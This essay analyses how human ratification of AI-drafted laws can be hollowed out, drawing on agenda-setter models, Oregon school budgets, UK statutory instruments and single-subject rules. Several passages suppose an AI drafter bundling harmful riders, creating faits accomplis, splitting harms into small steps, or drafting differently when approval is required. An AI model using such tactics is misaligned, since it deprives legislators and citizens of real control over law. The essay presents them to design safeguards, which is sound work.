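# Designing human ratification of AI-drafted policy to resist bundling and faits accomplis

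## AI drafts and human ratification today

Ratification is the human approval a proposal needs before it takes effect. Parliaments ratify treaties that diplomats have negotiated, and union members ratify pay deals that their officers have struck. AI systems have begun to draft bills, regulations and administrative plans, which officials or legislators then accept or reject. The usual reassurance is that a human still gives final approval, but how reassuring that is depends on what the approvers can do besides refuse.

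### The power to refuse and the power to direct

In a hypothetical block of flats, the owners vote once a year on a plan of works drawn up by a managing agent. They have veto power because they can reject the plan. But if it combines a roof repair with a new lobby, the block's rules do not let them approve only the repair, or put their own plan to the vote. Only the agent has directive power, which is the power to decide what people vote on or to amend it. In general terms, the agent is the proposer, who drafts the measure and chooses its contents and timing, and the owners are the ratifier. If the owners vote no, the roof keeps leaking. That outcome is the reversion point, and much of a veto's value depends on it (political scientists have a formal account of how much). An agent who knows that the owners dread another winter of leaks can add quite an expensive lobby to the plan and still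 expect them to approve it.

Legislatures normally hold both powers. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) gives figures for the US House of Representatives' work on the defence authorization bill for 2025. The committee's text ran to 1,008 pages. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338, and the version it passed had 1,484 pages. The House used its directive power to add nearly 500 pages to the committee's draft, and amending on that scale takes staff. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which Burke heads, employs nonpartisan attorneys who put members' policies into statutory language. It prepared 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). A legislature that has the legal right to amend but nobody able to write the amendments is not much better off than the flat owners.

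### AI drafting in the UAE and in Congress

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that AI agents can already generate legislation and even constitutions. The US Transportation Department plans to draft regulations with AI. The United Arab Emirates has gone further, and its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the office would bring all federal and local laws into one plan and use AI to connect them with court rulings, executive procedures and public services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. The AI would then regularly propose amendments to keep the law up to date with economic and social change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the government expected to cut the time legislation takes by up to 70 percent.

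In January 2026, the UAE government launched a white paper with more detail at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Cabinet's General Secretariat developed it with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a company in the Emirati AI group G42, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The plan centres on a machine-readable replica of all the country's laws. Officials could use it to check how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. It would detect gaps and conflicts, draft new legislation for review within parameters that humans set, and track each new law's effects against defined metrics. *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, summarises one of the plan's principles as ranking coherence and clarity above "faster law".

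Human oversight is another stated principle. Maryam Al Hammadi, minister of state and secretary-general of the UAE Cabinet, said at Davos that AI may inform decisions, but "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* gives a slightly more provisional version from the same session, in which AI advises and the human is in command "at this stage".

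By late 2026 the system was still under development. Al Hammadi said in November that the government wanted to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists, and that specialists would review the drafts it proposes, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The oversight principle is therefore a design commitment, and there is no public record yet of accepted and refused drafts to check it against. Specialists who can rewrite a draft have some directive power, but so does whoever decides which gaps in the law deserve a draft. The plan gives much of that work to the system, along with gathering reactions to proposed laws and measuring the results of those in force. The people who approve a draft would therefore get much of their information from the system that wrote it.

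In Washington, the change was unplanned. Congressional staff and outside groups have started writing bills with general-purpose chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and Burke's office has to check the drafts. Owen Dahlkamp of Politico interviewed eight current and former officials and reported on August 17, 2026, that this was straining the office. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, relays the central complaint that the office's attorneys spend longer repairing an AI-drafted bill than they would writing one from scratch. The complaint came from a person who has advised the office on the technology. Four staffers involved in drafting told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

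The mistakes in AI-drafted bills are mundane. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* mentions wrong terms and incorrect citations. Wade Ballou, who led the Office of the Legislative Counsel from 2016 to 2024, gave Politico the example of whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes the passage in which Ballou says AI would miss such nuances.

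Stan sets these reports beside figures from testimony that Burke gave in March 2026. The office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced. It had 78 attorneys, and 58 percent of them had less than ten years' service. Most of the work on those bills came before the period that Politico described, so the total is not a measure of the AI flood. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and Burke gave the same total that April, in testimony that mentions AI only as something the office was trying to understand better. Requests did rise by 72 percent, to 5,623, in the first 60 days of the next Congress. Burke gave no cause. AI is one possibility, and the change of administration in the same weeks is another.

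One of Burke's remedies for the backlog lets clients who bring their own text ask for formatting alone, without legal review. Burke presented this as triage, and not every client wants a full review. But it matters more for ratification than the totals do, because a bill written by a chatbot can reach the House in proper form without any of the office's attorneys having checked its substance.

The Politico interviews describe poor drafts, and the staffing figures show a shortage of experienced readers. None of this is evidence that AI drafters are outmanoeuvring anyone. A draft from a capable, strategic proposer would have correct citations and tax terms, and the problem would be what the proposer chose to include or leave out. Errors prompt attorneys to slow down. As models improve, drafts should contain fewer errors, so reviewers will lose that cue to read carefully, while remaining just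 as scarce.

Ballou's tax example hints at the harder problem. A deduction is usually worth more to people in higher tax brackets, while a credit can be worth the same to everyone, so choosing between them is a policy decision. According to TaxProf Blog, House members used to settle the concept of a tax provision first, and the long-serving drafter Ward Hussey then grilled the staff about consequences and alternatives before anyone wrote statutory language. The Ways and Means Committee abandoned that order in the mid-1990s, when it began to require legislative text before the session at which members work through a bill. Drafting with a chatbot goes further in the same direction. If a staffer types in an idea and gets back text with a deduction in it, a policy choice that no elected person made has slipped into the draft.

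### Formal authority and actual influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the fullest statement of the worry that people could keep the vote but lose their influence, so that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". In its account, states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can withhold their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second pressure, though less visible, may matter more. Their example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens. If AI comes to generate most of the revenue, run the security services and administer the law, a state could hold every election on schedule and still lose much of its reason to respond to the result.

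In one scenario for legislation, politicians still make the decisions but turn to AI for advice on what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. Each kind of advice looks harmless on its own, but a legislator who gets all of it from one source has little independent ground for voting no. Oversight boards may not help much, because human reviewers of complex AI decisions might have to rely on AI too. This can happen without anyone planning it, because governments adopt AI systems that are cheaper and more consistent than officials, and because other governments are adopting them.

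Kulveit and colleagues base this forecast on mechanisms and do not measure lost influence in any actual legislature. The rentier analogy is also weaker than they suggest. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If that case is any guide, the order of events matters a great deal, and rules that legislators adopt while they can still judge a draft for themselves may hold up later. The narrower point about ratification still holds, since voters can keep their constitutional right to reject a text while losing the ability to form a view of it.

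In November 2026, leaders of AI companies disagreed publicly about how much decision-making to hand over to AI. Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will and said that AI should stay subject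 to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Legislative drafting does not fall clearly on either side of Amodei's line, because writing a bill is a bounded task but the resulting law governs people. If AI wrote every bill and a parliament voted on each one, humans would remain in charge in the plain sense of the phrase, but the AI would hold almost all the directive power.

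### How a proposer can empty a veto

Bundling means joining separate measures so that people can only accept or reject them together. Suppose a draft law renews flood relief and, forty pages later, lets an agency keep citizens' location data. A legislator who wants the relief in place before the rains has to accept both provisions.

A fait accompli is a change, made before a vote or hard to undo after it, that worsens the reversion point, which is the outcome if the vote fails. For example, a city's AI planning system might move all benefit records to a new platform as a pilot before the council votes on the platform in the spring. If the council then voted no, the city would have to pay for a second migration.

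Small steps are measures that are each too minor to reject but add up to a change the ratifier would have refused. Suppose police may keep certain records for 30 days, and twelve successive amendments each lengthen the period by a tenth. The limit ends up at about 94 days, although legislators never voted on tripling it, because they compared each amendment only with the limit then in force.

Human lobbyists and ministers do all of this on purpose, but an AI proposer could come to do the same without any hostile aim if its developers or users reward drafts that win approval. Suppose a ratifier values measure A at +5 and measure B at −3. In separate votes, A passes and B fails. As a package they are worth +2, so both pass. The package scores better whether the developer counts the share of drafts approved (one out of one, rather than one out of two) or the number of provisions that become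 law (two rather than one). Training or selecting a system on either score will therefore tend to favour bundles, even if no one set out to pass B.

Splitting a harmful measure into small steps can also get it past a ratifier. Suppose opposing a measure takes time and political credit that the ratifier values at 1. The ratifier will then let through anything that does less harm than that. Measure B, valued at −3, is therefore rejected as a whole but passes when split into six steps of −0.5 each.

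This is an inference from incentives, and neither the Emirati nor the American reports describe a system that behaves this way. The incentive could exist even if approval isn't the official goal. Al Bayan reports that Al Hammadi wants to judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life, which is a better target than approval. But the government also aims to issue laws up to 70 percent faster, and drafts take longer when reviewers send them back. A system tuned for speed would therefore be pushed somewhat toward the same behavior.

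Four kinds of safeguard can counter these manoeuvres. An itemized vote lets the ratifier decide on each separable part of a proposal; in the example above, A would pass and B would fail. A reversibility requirement allows a measure to pass only if people can undo it at a stated cost and within a stated time. Similarly, a sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless the ratifier renews it. Both address changes that become hard to reverse after the vote, but do less about changes that come before it. A cumulative-effect review assesses the combined effect of many measures against a fixed baseline, so reviewers compare the 94-day limit with the original 30 days instead of the 86 days that the previous amendment allowed. A cooling-off period is a compulsory wait between publication and the vote, or between the vote and implementation, which gives people time to find provisions such as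 the location-data clause on page forty.

All of these safeguards take time or add inconvenience, so one test of each is whether a government or company will keep it when a rival without it moves faster. The other is whether it still works when the drafter is far more capable than its reviewers. Itemized votes, for instance, require someone who can tell which parts of a bill are separable, and a drafter can make that very hard by writing every clause to depend on the others.

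## What a veto is worth when someone else writes the proposal

The flat owners in the earlier example would approve a roof repair with a new lobby attached if the lobby was not too expensive. Economists have worked out the equivalent limit for public budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law, such as last year's budget or zero. In the model, the official wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what the voters will accept.

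### The take-it-or-leave-it model

Suppose there is a single ratifier and policies differ only on one scale, such as millions spent on a programme. Let r be the ratifier's ideal, q the reversion point and x the proposal. Assume the ratifier minds overspending and underspending equally, so that only the distance from r matters. The ratifier then accepts x if |x − r| is no greater than |q − r|. (Romer and Rosenthal make a weaker assumption, that each voter has one favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction.)

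Suppose r = 3, q = 0 and the proposer would like 10. A no vote leaves the ratifier 3 short of the ideal. Any x from 0 to 6 is at least as good as that, so the proposer proposes 6 and it passes. The ratifier ends up 3 over the ideal instead of 3 under and has gained nothing from the vote. This assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal do, that the ratifier votes yes when indifferent, but a cautious proposer would propose 5.9.

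Without the veto, the proposer would have taken 10, which is 7 away from the ratifier's ideal of 3. The veto brought the outcome 4 closer to that ideal. Directive power would have closed the whole gap, because a ratifier who could choose x would choose 3. How much a veto helps depends on the reversion point, q. As long as q is no higher than the ratifier's ideal, r, the proposer can get 2r − q or 10, whichever is less.

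| Reversion point q | Proposer gets | Ratifier's distance from ideal | Saved by the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| −2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| −4 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

The legal right to refuse is the same in every row. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must demolish a bridge in order to replace it. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, although in ordinary cost-benefit terms the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department wins a budget that every voter would prefer to cut.

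People can therefore do better with less veto power. If officials may spend 2 without asking anyone, a no vote leaves spending at 2 instead of 0, and the most the officials can get is 4 instead of 6. Romer and Rosenthal call this result seemingly perverse. It occurs because voters who must approve all spending get nothing when they refuse, which makes refusing very unattractive.

With many voters, the proposer needs the support of only half of them, and r belongs to whichever voter casts the deciding vote. In the bridge example, the deciding voter changes with the reversion point and is often not the one in the middle. A proposer facing a legislature therefore has some choice about whom to satisfy.

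### Three ways round the veto

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the reversion point and the proposer can't change it. A fait accompli breaks that assumption. If the proposer can make refusal worse before the vote, so that q falls from 0 to −2, the ratifier will accept anything up to 8, and the proposer gets 8. In this range, each unit of damage to the fallback gains the proposer one more unit. The city that moved its benefit records before the vote is in this position.

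A proposer can also start carrying out the plan before the vote. If the plan has already reached 8 by the day of the vote and nobody can undo it, refusing leaves the ratifier with 8. For the ratifier, this is equivalent to the damaged fallback, but the proposer no longer needs the ratifier's approval.

The 1978 model has only one issue, and bundling adds a second. Suppose one item is worth +5 to the ratifier, compared with doing nothing, and another is worth −4. The package passes at +1, and a greedier proposer could have attached something worth −5. The proposer can attach unwanted items up to the value the ratifier places on the first item, and that value rises when refusal gets worse. If the first item is relief money and a flood raises its value from 5 to 9, the proposer can attach another 4 of harm.

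Even the plain proposal of 6 was a bundle in a sense. Each of its first 3 units moved the policy closer to the ratifier's ideal, and each of the next 3 moved it further away. A ratifier who could vote unit by unit would have stopped at 3.

For the same reason, small steps fail against a single, fully attentive ratifier. Such a ratifier accepts a step only if it makes things no worse than they were just before, so a series of accepted steps can't make things worse either, however long it is. Going gradually also leaves the proposer worse off here, because each accepted step towards 3 improves the reversion point for the next vote. The proposer ends up with 3, where one large demand would have brought 6.

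Small steps therefore need a lapse somewhere. Suppose the ratifier notices only losses above 1, and the proposer offers twenty changes that each cost 0.5. All twenty pass, for a total loss of 10. A cost of objecting has the same effect, as with the legislator who lets small harms go to save political credit. (A majority can also drift step by step with every member fully alert, because different members can make up the majority each time.)

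The loss of 10 from small steps differs from the other losses because the inattentive ratifier would have been better off voting no to everything without reading it. A ratifier who accepts a bundle is no worse off than if it had refused, and the same is true of a fait accompli once the damage is done.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon provided an unusually good test because reversion points there varied for reasons that had little to do with current politics. A school district could raise taxes up to a certain amount without a vote but needed a referendum to exceed it. That amount depended on a base tied to the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 percent a year. Some districts had inherited a comfortable base, but many had a base of zero. If voters always got what the median voter wanted, the base should have made no difference to current budgets. On Romer and Rosenthal's account,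 districts with a low base should spend more.

The studies found that a harsher reversion point went with higher spending. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) summarises the earlier estimates, in which models that included the reversion point explained spending significantly better than the median-voter model did. Proposers had the most leverage where the reversion budget was too small to keep the schools open. In some districts where voters refused the budget, schools stayed shut for several months.

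The more persuasive evidence comes from a change in the rule. From 1987 to 1990 Oregon had a "safety net", under which a district whose voters rejected its budget kept at least the previous year's budget in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Voters had the same veto as before, but it became more useful because the law had raised the fallback, q.

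Romer and Rosenthal had a hand in most of this work, so independent evidence is useful. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986 and concluded that large ones used low fallbacks and implied threats of closure to extract more spending than voters wanted. Size also seems to matter in New York, where Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. So whether a monopoly on proposals leads to exploitation depends on the proposer's goals, which for an AI system depend on how its developers trained it and what its users ask for.

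The model assumes that the proposer knows the voters' limit exactly, and that assumption fared badly in Oregon. A superintendent with that knowledge would win every referendum narrowly, but of 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971, only 69 passed a budget at the first attempt. Another 25 needed two votes, 13 needed three and four needed four. Superintendents misjudged turnout or opinion, and Ladha and colleagues found no sign that superintendents learned from a lost vote. Some may have risked losing deliberately, though, because the law allowed several attempts in a year. A proposer who can come back with a smaller budget has reason to try a large one first.

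Many voters also did not realise how much money their district received from the state, so they thought a no vote would leave the schools poorer than it would. In the model, the ratifier decides based on what it believes q to be. If the true reversion point is 0 but the ratifier believes it is −2, the proposer gets 8 without having damaged anything, and the ratifier ends up 5 from its ideal when a refusal would have left it 3 away.

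Both kinds of ignorance matter when an AI system drafts policy. A system with a legislature's voting record could probably estimate what the legislature would accept better than a superintendent could guess at turnout, and it could produce a revised draft the same afternoon. The mistakes that protected some Oregon voters would then become rarer. If the people approving a draft also rely on the system that wrote it to learn what happens if they refuse, as they might under the Emirati plan, that system could supply both the proposal and their idea of q.

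### Statutory instruments in the UK Parliament

Oregon's voters rejected proposals fairly often, but the UK Parliament hardly ever does so when it votes on statutory instruments, the rules that ministers make under powers given by an earlier Act. With a few exceptions, neither House can amend these instruments. The Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, counted 16 rejections among more than 169,000 instruments in the 65 years to the end of 2014, or about 0.01 percent (Fox, 2015, *Licence to kill?*).

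That total includes many instruments that Parliament never examines. Blackwell, in *Delegated Legislation*, says that over 3,000 are made each year and Parliament scrutinises about 1,200. If that proportion held throughout, the rejection rate is nearer one in 4,000 than one in 10,000. Some of the rejections, however, were not acts of defiance. A list that the government gave the House of Lords in 2002, published in Hansard (2002), the official record of debates, has 17 entries for the House of Commons since the war, including a few documents that were not strictly statutory instruments. In six of them the government itself moved the rejection. The rate is tiny however one counts, and attempts still fail by wide margins. On February 4, 2026, the Lords voted 295 to 62 against a motion to reject new public order regulations, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026).

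One reading is that the veto goes unused. Blackwell (2015), in *How the Strathclyde review could empower the government*, reports interviews in which many MPs did not know how to challenge a statutory instrument. Several said that party whips had told them to get on with constituency correspondence during the committee meetings. The most common type of instrument is already law when it reaches Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to annul it, but the government decides whether the Commons gets time for a debate. Ministers laid over 800 of these in the 2019–21 session. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, counted eight that MPs debated, five of them after the 40 days had passed.

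The other reading is that drafters anticipate the veto and leave out whatever would provoke it. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, a well-informed proposer never loses a vote. The ratifier approves 4 when the reversion point is 2 and approves 10 when it is −4. The veto constrains the proposer a good deal in the first case and not at all in the second, but the rejection rate is zero in both. Frequent rejections don't show that a veto is a strong constraint either. Oregon voters turned down 38 percent of first proposals, and the districts still used the fallback to get large budgets through.

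There is some direct evidence that ministers anticipate a veto. Fox reports that they withdrew 13 instruments in the first months of the 2015–16 session, mainly because the instruments were defective or the government could not win the vote. She doesn't separate the two reasons, but the difference matters because correcting a typing error is not a concession. *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (England, 2024) records seven withdrawals among 459 instruments in a later session, and ministers had laid six of the seven again. Blackwell argues that the Lords' veto gives Lords committees leverage and makes departments more careful, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

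The best-known clash supports both readings. In October 2015 the Lords voted to delay regulations cutting tax credits, and a month later the government dropped the cuts, so the veto could still stop something large. But ministers also commissioned a review of the Lords' powers, and one option was to remove the veto. The review instead proposed a weaker power to ask the Commons to think again, and the government took no action. According to Lord Thomas of Gresford, a Liberal Democrat peer whose speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]* (2024), the Labour Party, then in opposition, did not support outright rejection of any instrument afterwards. A ratifier that risks losing its powers will accept more than it otherwise would, because its reversion point includes that risk. It may also gain little by refusing. Fox points out that ministers could have changed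 one word of the tax credit regulations and laid them again, and by convention the Lords would then have passed them.

For most statutory instruments, the veto seems to be idle rather than shaping what drafters write. Drafters have little reason to anticipate a vote that is unlikely to happen. Many instruments also contain little to object to, so few rejections would be expected anyway. MPs tabled motions against only 13 of those 800 or so instruments in 2019–21. Anticipation probably matters for the handful that are contentious enough to attract the Lords' attention.

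A government can't show that ratifiers control AI-drafted policy by publishing how often they reject it, whether the number is high or low. It would help more to see how drafts change when the veto changes. With human officials, that takes a reform like Oregon's safety net, but officials could give an AI system the same brief twice, saying in only one version that legislators must approve the result and in the other that no approval is necessary. If the draft that needs no approval goes further, the prospect of a vote is restraining the other one. If the two are the same, either the system wouldn't go further even without a veto or the vote is not affecting it, and someone would have to read the drafts to find out which. The test also assumes that the system doesn't recognise it as a test.

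### Where each safeguard enters the model

The most direct remedy is to let the ratifier choose x, or at least change it. The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) would go partway by letting MPs approve an instrument on condition that ministers make stated changes. Drafts from several proposers would also reduce any one proposer's control over x. The other safeguards leave the proposer in charge of drafting and change other parts of the model.

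Itemized votes restrict the form that x can take. The proposer can no longer offer the +5 and −4 items only as a package, so the first passes, the second fails and the ratifier gets 5 instead of 1. But itemized votes don't change q. If the item the ratifier wants is too big, at 6 when the ratifier would prefer 3, a separate vote on it is still a choice between 6 and nothing.

Reversibility requirements and sunset clauses affect the reversion point at later votes. Reversibility requirements keep the old state of affairs recoverable at a known cost, so a measure passed this year can't lower next year's q to −2. A sunset clause makes expiry the default, which doesn't always help the ratifier. When Congress was considering regular expiry and review of federal programmes in the 1970s, Romer and Rosenthal warned that a fallback of zero would strengthen the agency running any programme that a majority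 was unwilling to lose. The agency would be in the position of an Oregon superintendent whose district had no tax base. Neither safeguard restores a q that the proposer has worsened before the first vote. Preventing that would take a rule against starting work early.

In a cumulative-effect review, the ratifier measures losses from the original position rather than from the previous step. Each of the twenty changes causes a loss of 0.5, which goes unnoticed on its own because it is below the threshold of 1. The third change brings the total loss to 1.5, which is over the threshold, so the ratifier can stop there.

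Cooling-off periods do not change x, q or r, but they give the ratifier time to estimate them better. Voters might learn about the state aid and see that refusal is less dreadful than they thought. Extra time can also lower the threshold at which a ratifier notices a loss. If the threshold drops from 1 to 0.4, the ratifier would notice all twenty steps of 0.5. A proposer who knows the new threshold can still reach the same total by switching to 34 steps of 0.3, and the extra drafting would take an AI system very little effort.

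## Itemized votes

Itemized votes worked well in the take-it-or-leave-it model because everyone could see that the package held two items, one good and one bad. A real draft is continuous text, so someone has to decide where one item ends and the next begins.

### Dividing a draft and putting it back together

Suppose an AI system drafts a flood bill for a 100-member legislature. The bill sets up relief payments, raises a property levy to pay for them, lets an agency keep citizens' location data, and moves the building-code office to another ministry.

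Someone other than the proposer should divide the bill, because the proposer could declare the whole bill a single item. A nonpartisan drafting office like the one in the US House, a committee, or a court could do it. Whoever divides the bill needs a test for which provisions are separable. Under a simple legal test, a provision is separable if it could take effect even if the others failed. The location-data clause passes that test, and so does the levy, since a government can collect money without spending it on flood victims.

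But hardly any legislator wants the levy without the relief, so the divider also has to consider preferences. Let v(A), v(B) and v(AB) be the values a ratifier places on passing A alone, B alone and both, compared with passing neither. A and B are separable for that ratifier if v(AB) = v(A) + v(B). If the location-data clause is worth −4 whether or not the relief passes, it is separable from the relief. Now suppose that relief without the levy to fund it is worth −1 (people apply and get nothing), the levy without relief is worth −3, and the two together are worth 2. The separate values add up to −4, so the combination contributes 6, which separate votes could lose. The divider should keep the levy and the relief together or make one conditional on the other.

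The legislature then votes on each item. Afterwards, drafters delete what failed, repair the cross-references and check that the remaining text still works. Finally, the legislature votes on the reassembled bill, because each part can win a majority even when every member would reject the whole.

### Single-subject rules

The constitutions of 43 US states limit each law to one subject, according to CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024). Courts sometimes enforce the limit, as North Dakota's Supreme Court did when it struck down an omnibus bill in 2023. Marshfield's *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (2026) counts 18 states that apply a similar rule to citizen initiatives, the laws that voters can propose and pass without the legislature. The idea goes back at least to 98 BC, when Rome banned laws that joined unrelated provisions. Roman lawmakers had been passing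 unpopular measures by tying them to popular ones.

Legal scholars call that practice riding. It differs from logrolling, in which two minorities pass their separate measures by voting for both. *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006) argues that logrolling is not necessarily harmful and that riding is the greater threat. Riding is also the more likely problem with an AI drafter, because logrolling requires at least two groups of ratifiers with something to trade, while a lone proposer can attach a rider to any bill that people badly want.

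Courts have struggled to decide what counts as a single subject, and no state constitution defines the word. Marshfield explains that any two provisions share a subject if it is defined broadly enough, and that even one provision covers several subjects if they are defined narrowly enough. In 1998, Florida's Supreme Court considered an initiative to ban limits imposed "by law or contract" on patients' choice of health care provider. It found two subjects, one for laws and another for contracts. But Washington's Supreme Court upheld an initiative that banned certain animal traps and certain poisons, because both were ways of trapping and killing animals. Either court could have used the other's approach to reach the opposite result with equal logic.

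Strict courts consider whether a reasonable voter could support one part of a measure and oppose another. This is the preference test applied to hypothetical voters, because judges have no data on real ones. Marshfield objects that a judge can imagine such a voter for almost any text, but the test still has some use. In 1994, Florida's court blocked an initiative that combined restoring the Everglades wetlands with making the sugar industry pay for it. The judges thought that many people who favoured the restoration might oppose this way of funding it, which seems a fair guess.

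So much discretion gives judges a share of directive power. Matsusaka and Hasen (2011), in *Judges' Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases*, examined 765 votes by appeal judges in 154 cases from five states. Where courts applied the rule leniently, judges upheld 88.3 percent of the initiatives that matched their party's politics and 80.6 percent of the others. Where courts applied it strictly, the figures were 83.2 and 41.1 percent. The coding was crude, and initiatives with no clear political leaning counted as ones the judge disagreed with. But the same coding produced only a small gap in the lenient states, so it probably doesn't explain the large gap in the strict ones. Marshfield also mentions a 2011 study in which Gilbert found that both law and ideology influenced the judges. An office that divided AI-drafted bills would have similar discretion. It could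 split a bill it disliked until nothing in it worked, or leave a rider it liked attached.

There is little evidence on whether single-subject rules leave the public better off. Hasen and Matsusaka (2011), in *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?*, knew of no study showing that initiatives with several subjects had harmed anyone, and Marshfield knows of none showing that strict enforcement helps. Marshfield also argues that voters compare a package with the status quo, so the majority considers any package that passes an improvement. Even if so, separate votes could have given that majority more of what it wanted.

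Marshfield worries little about this, partly because initiative campaigns are competitive. The best evidence is political scientist Arthur Lupia's survey of Californians who voted in 1988 on five long, conflicting car insurance initiatives, one of them 122 pages long. Voters who knew little about the contents but used a well-known information shortcut, such as an interest group's position, voted almost exactly as well-informed voters did. A legislature that gets both its drafts and its briefings from one AI system has no rival campaigns to learn from, so itemized votes would help it more than they would help California voters.

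Most American courts remove an offending initiative from the ballot, which protects voters from the rider but also denies them the part they wanted. Nevada's Supreme Court came closer to an itemized vote in 1996, when it ordered the state to split an initiative setting term limits for judges and other officials into two questions on the next ballot. In Switzerland, parliament can invalidate all or only part of a popular initiative that lacks the unity of subject matter the constitution requires. Unity means an intrinsic connection between the parts, which is no easier to define than "subject".

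Dividing a bill before the vote also avoids relying on a court challenge that may come too late. In *Allied Health & Chiropractic, L.L.C. v. State* (August 2026), the Ohio Supreme Court considered two statutes whose earlier amendments had allegedly broken the state's one-subject rule. Later bills had since replaced the contested wording, and the court held that the new versions stood regardless of any defect in the old ones. Litigation takes years, and an AI system can redraft a statute in minutes, so the contested wording could be replaced long before a court rules on it.

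### Items that depend on each other

Suppose three councillors vote on a library, a swimming pool and a bus station, and the council can afford only two of them. One councillor votes for the library and the pool (YYN), another for the library and the bus station (YNY), and the third for the pool and the bus station (NYY). Each project passes by two votes to one, so the result is YYY, which no councillor voted for and the council can't afford. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) use the title phrase for any result in which the winning combination has the fewest supporters, or ties for the fewest.

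In an earlier version of the paper, Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots on 28 state propositions from November 1990. None of these voters had chosen the combination that won in the county. They concede that this is not very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations. Three related propositions on the same ballot, all about borrowing for the environment, are better evidence. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, and fewer than 6 percent of voters had chosen it. About 26 percent had voted for all three and 25 percent against all three.

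A result that is nobody's first choice isn't necessarily bad. If the council could afford all three projects, each councillor would get both of their favourites plus one they might only mildly dislike. But suppose each councillor values two projects at 2 and the third at −5. Every project still passes by two votes to one, and every councillor ends up at −1, worse off than if the council had built nothing, even though the items are fully separable for each of them. A final vote on the whole list would prevent this, because all three councillors would vote against it.

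When items do depend on each other, a smaller disagreement is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the 100 legislators divide as follows on the flood bill:

| Members | What they want | Vote on relief | Vote on levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Relief paid for by the levy | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | Relief without the levy | Yes | No |
| 35 | Neither | No | No |

Relief passes by 65 to 35 and the levy fails by 40 to 60, so the government owes payments it has no money to make. If the 40 who voted for the levy would rather have no relief than unfunded relief, then they and the 35 who opposed relief, 75 members in all, think the result is worse than doing nothing. Similarly, if Florida's court had split the Everglades initiative instead of blocking it, voters could have approved the restoration and refused the sugar industry's money.

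It would help if the text said that relief starts only when the levy has passed, because the 25 could then no longer get relief for free. As long as at least 11 of them prefer relief with the levy to no relief at all, the levy has 51 potential votes. Voting on the levy first has a similar effect, because members then know whether there is money when they vote on the relief. But no order works for every set of linked items. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) studied voters who think ahead as they vote on one issue after another, and showed that changing the order can't completely prevent these paradoxes.

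The final vote is a useful safeguard here too, since 75 members would reject unfunded relief. Members again vote on a package, but it contains only items that a majority has already accepted individually. If the location-data clause fails in its own vote, it can't be included in the final package.

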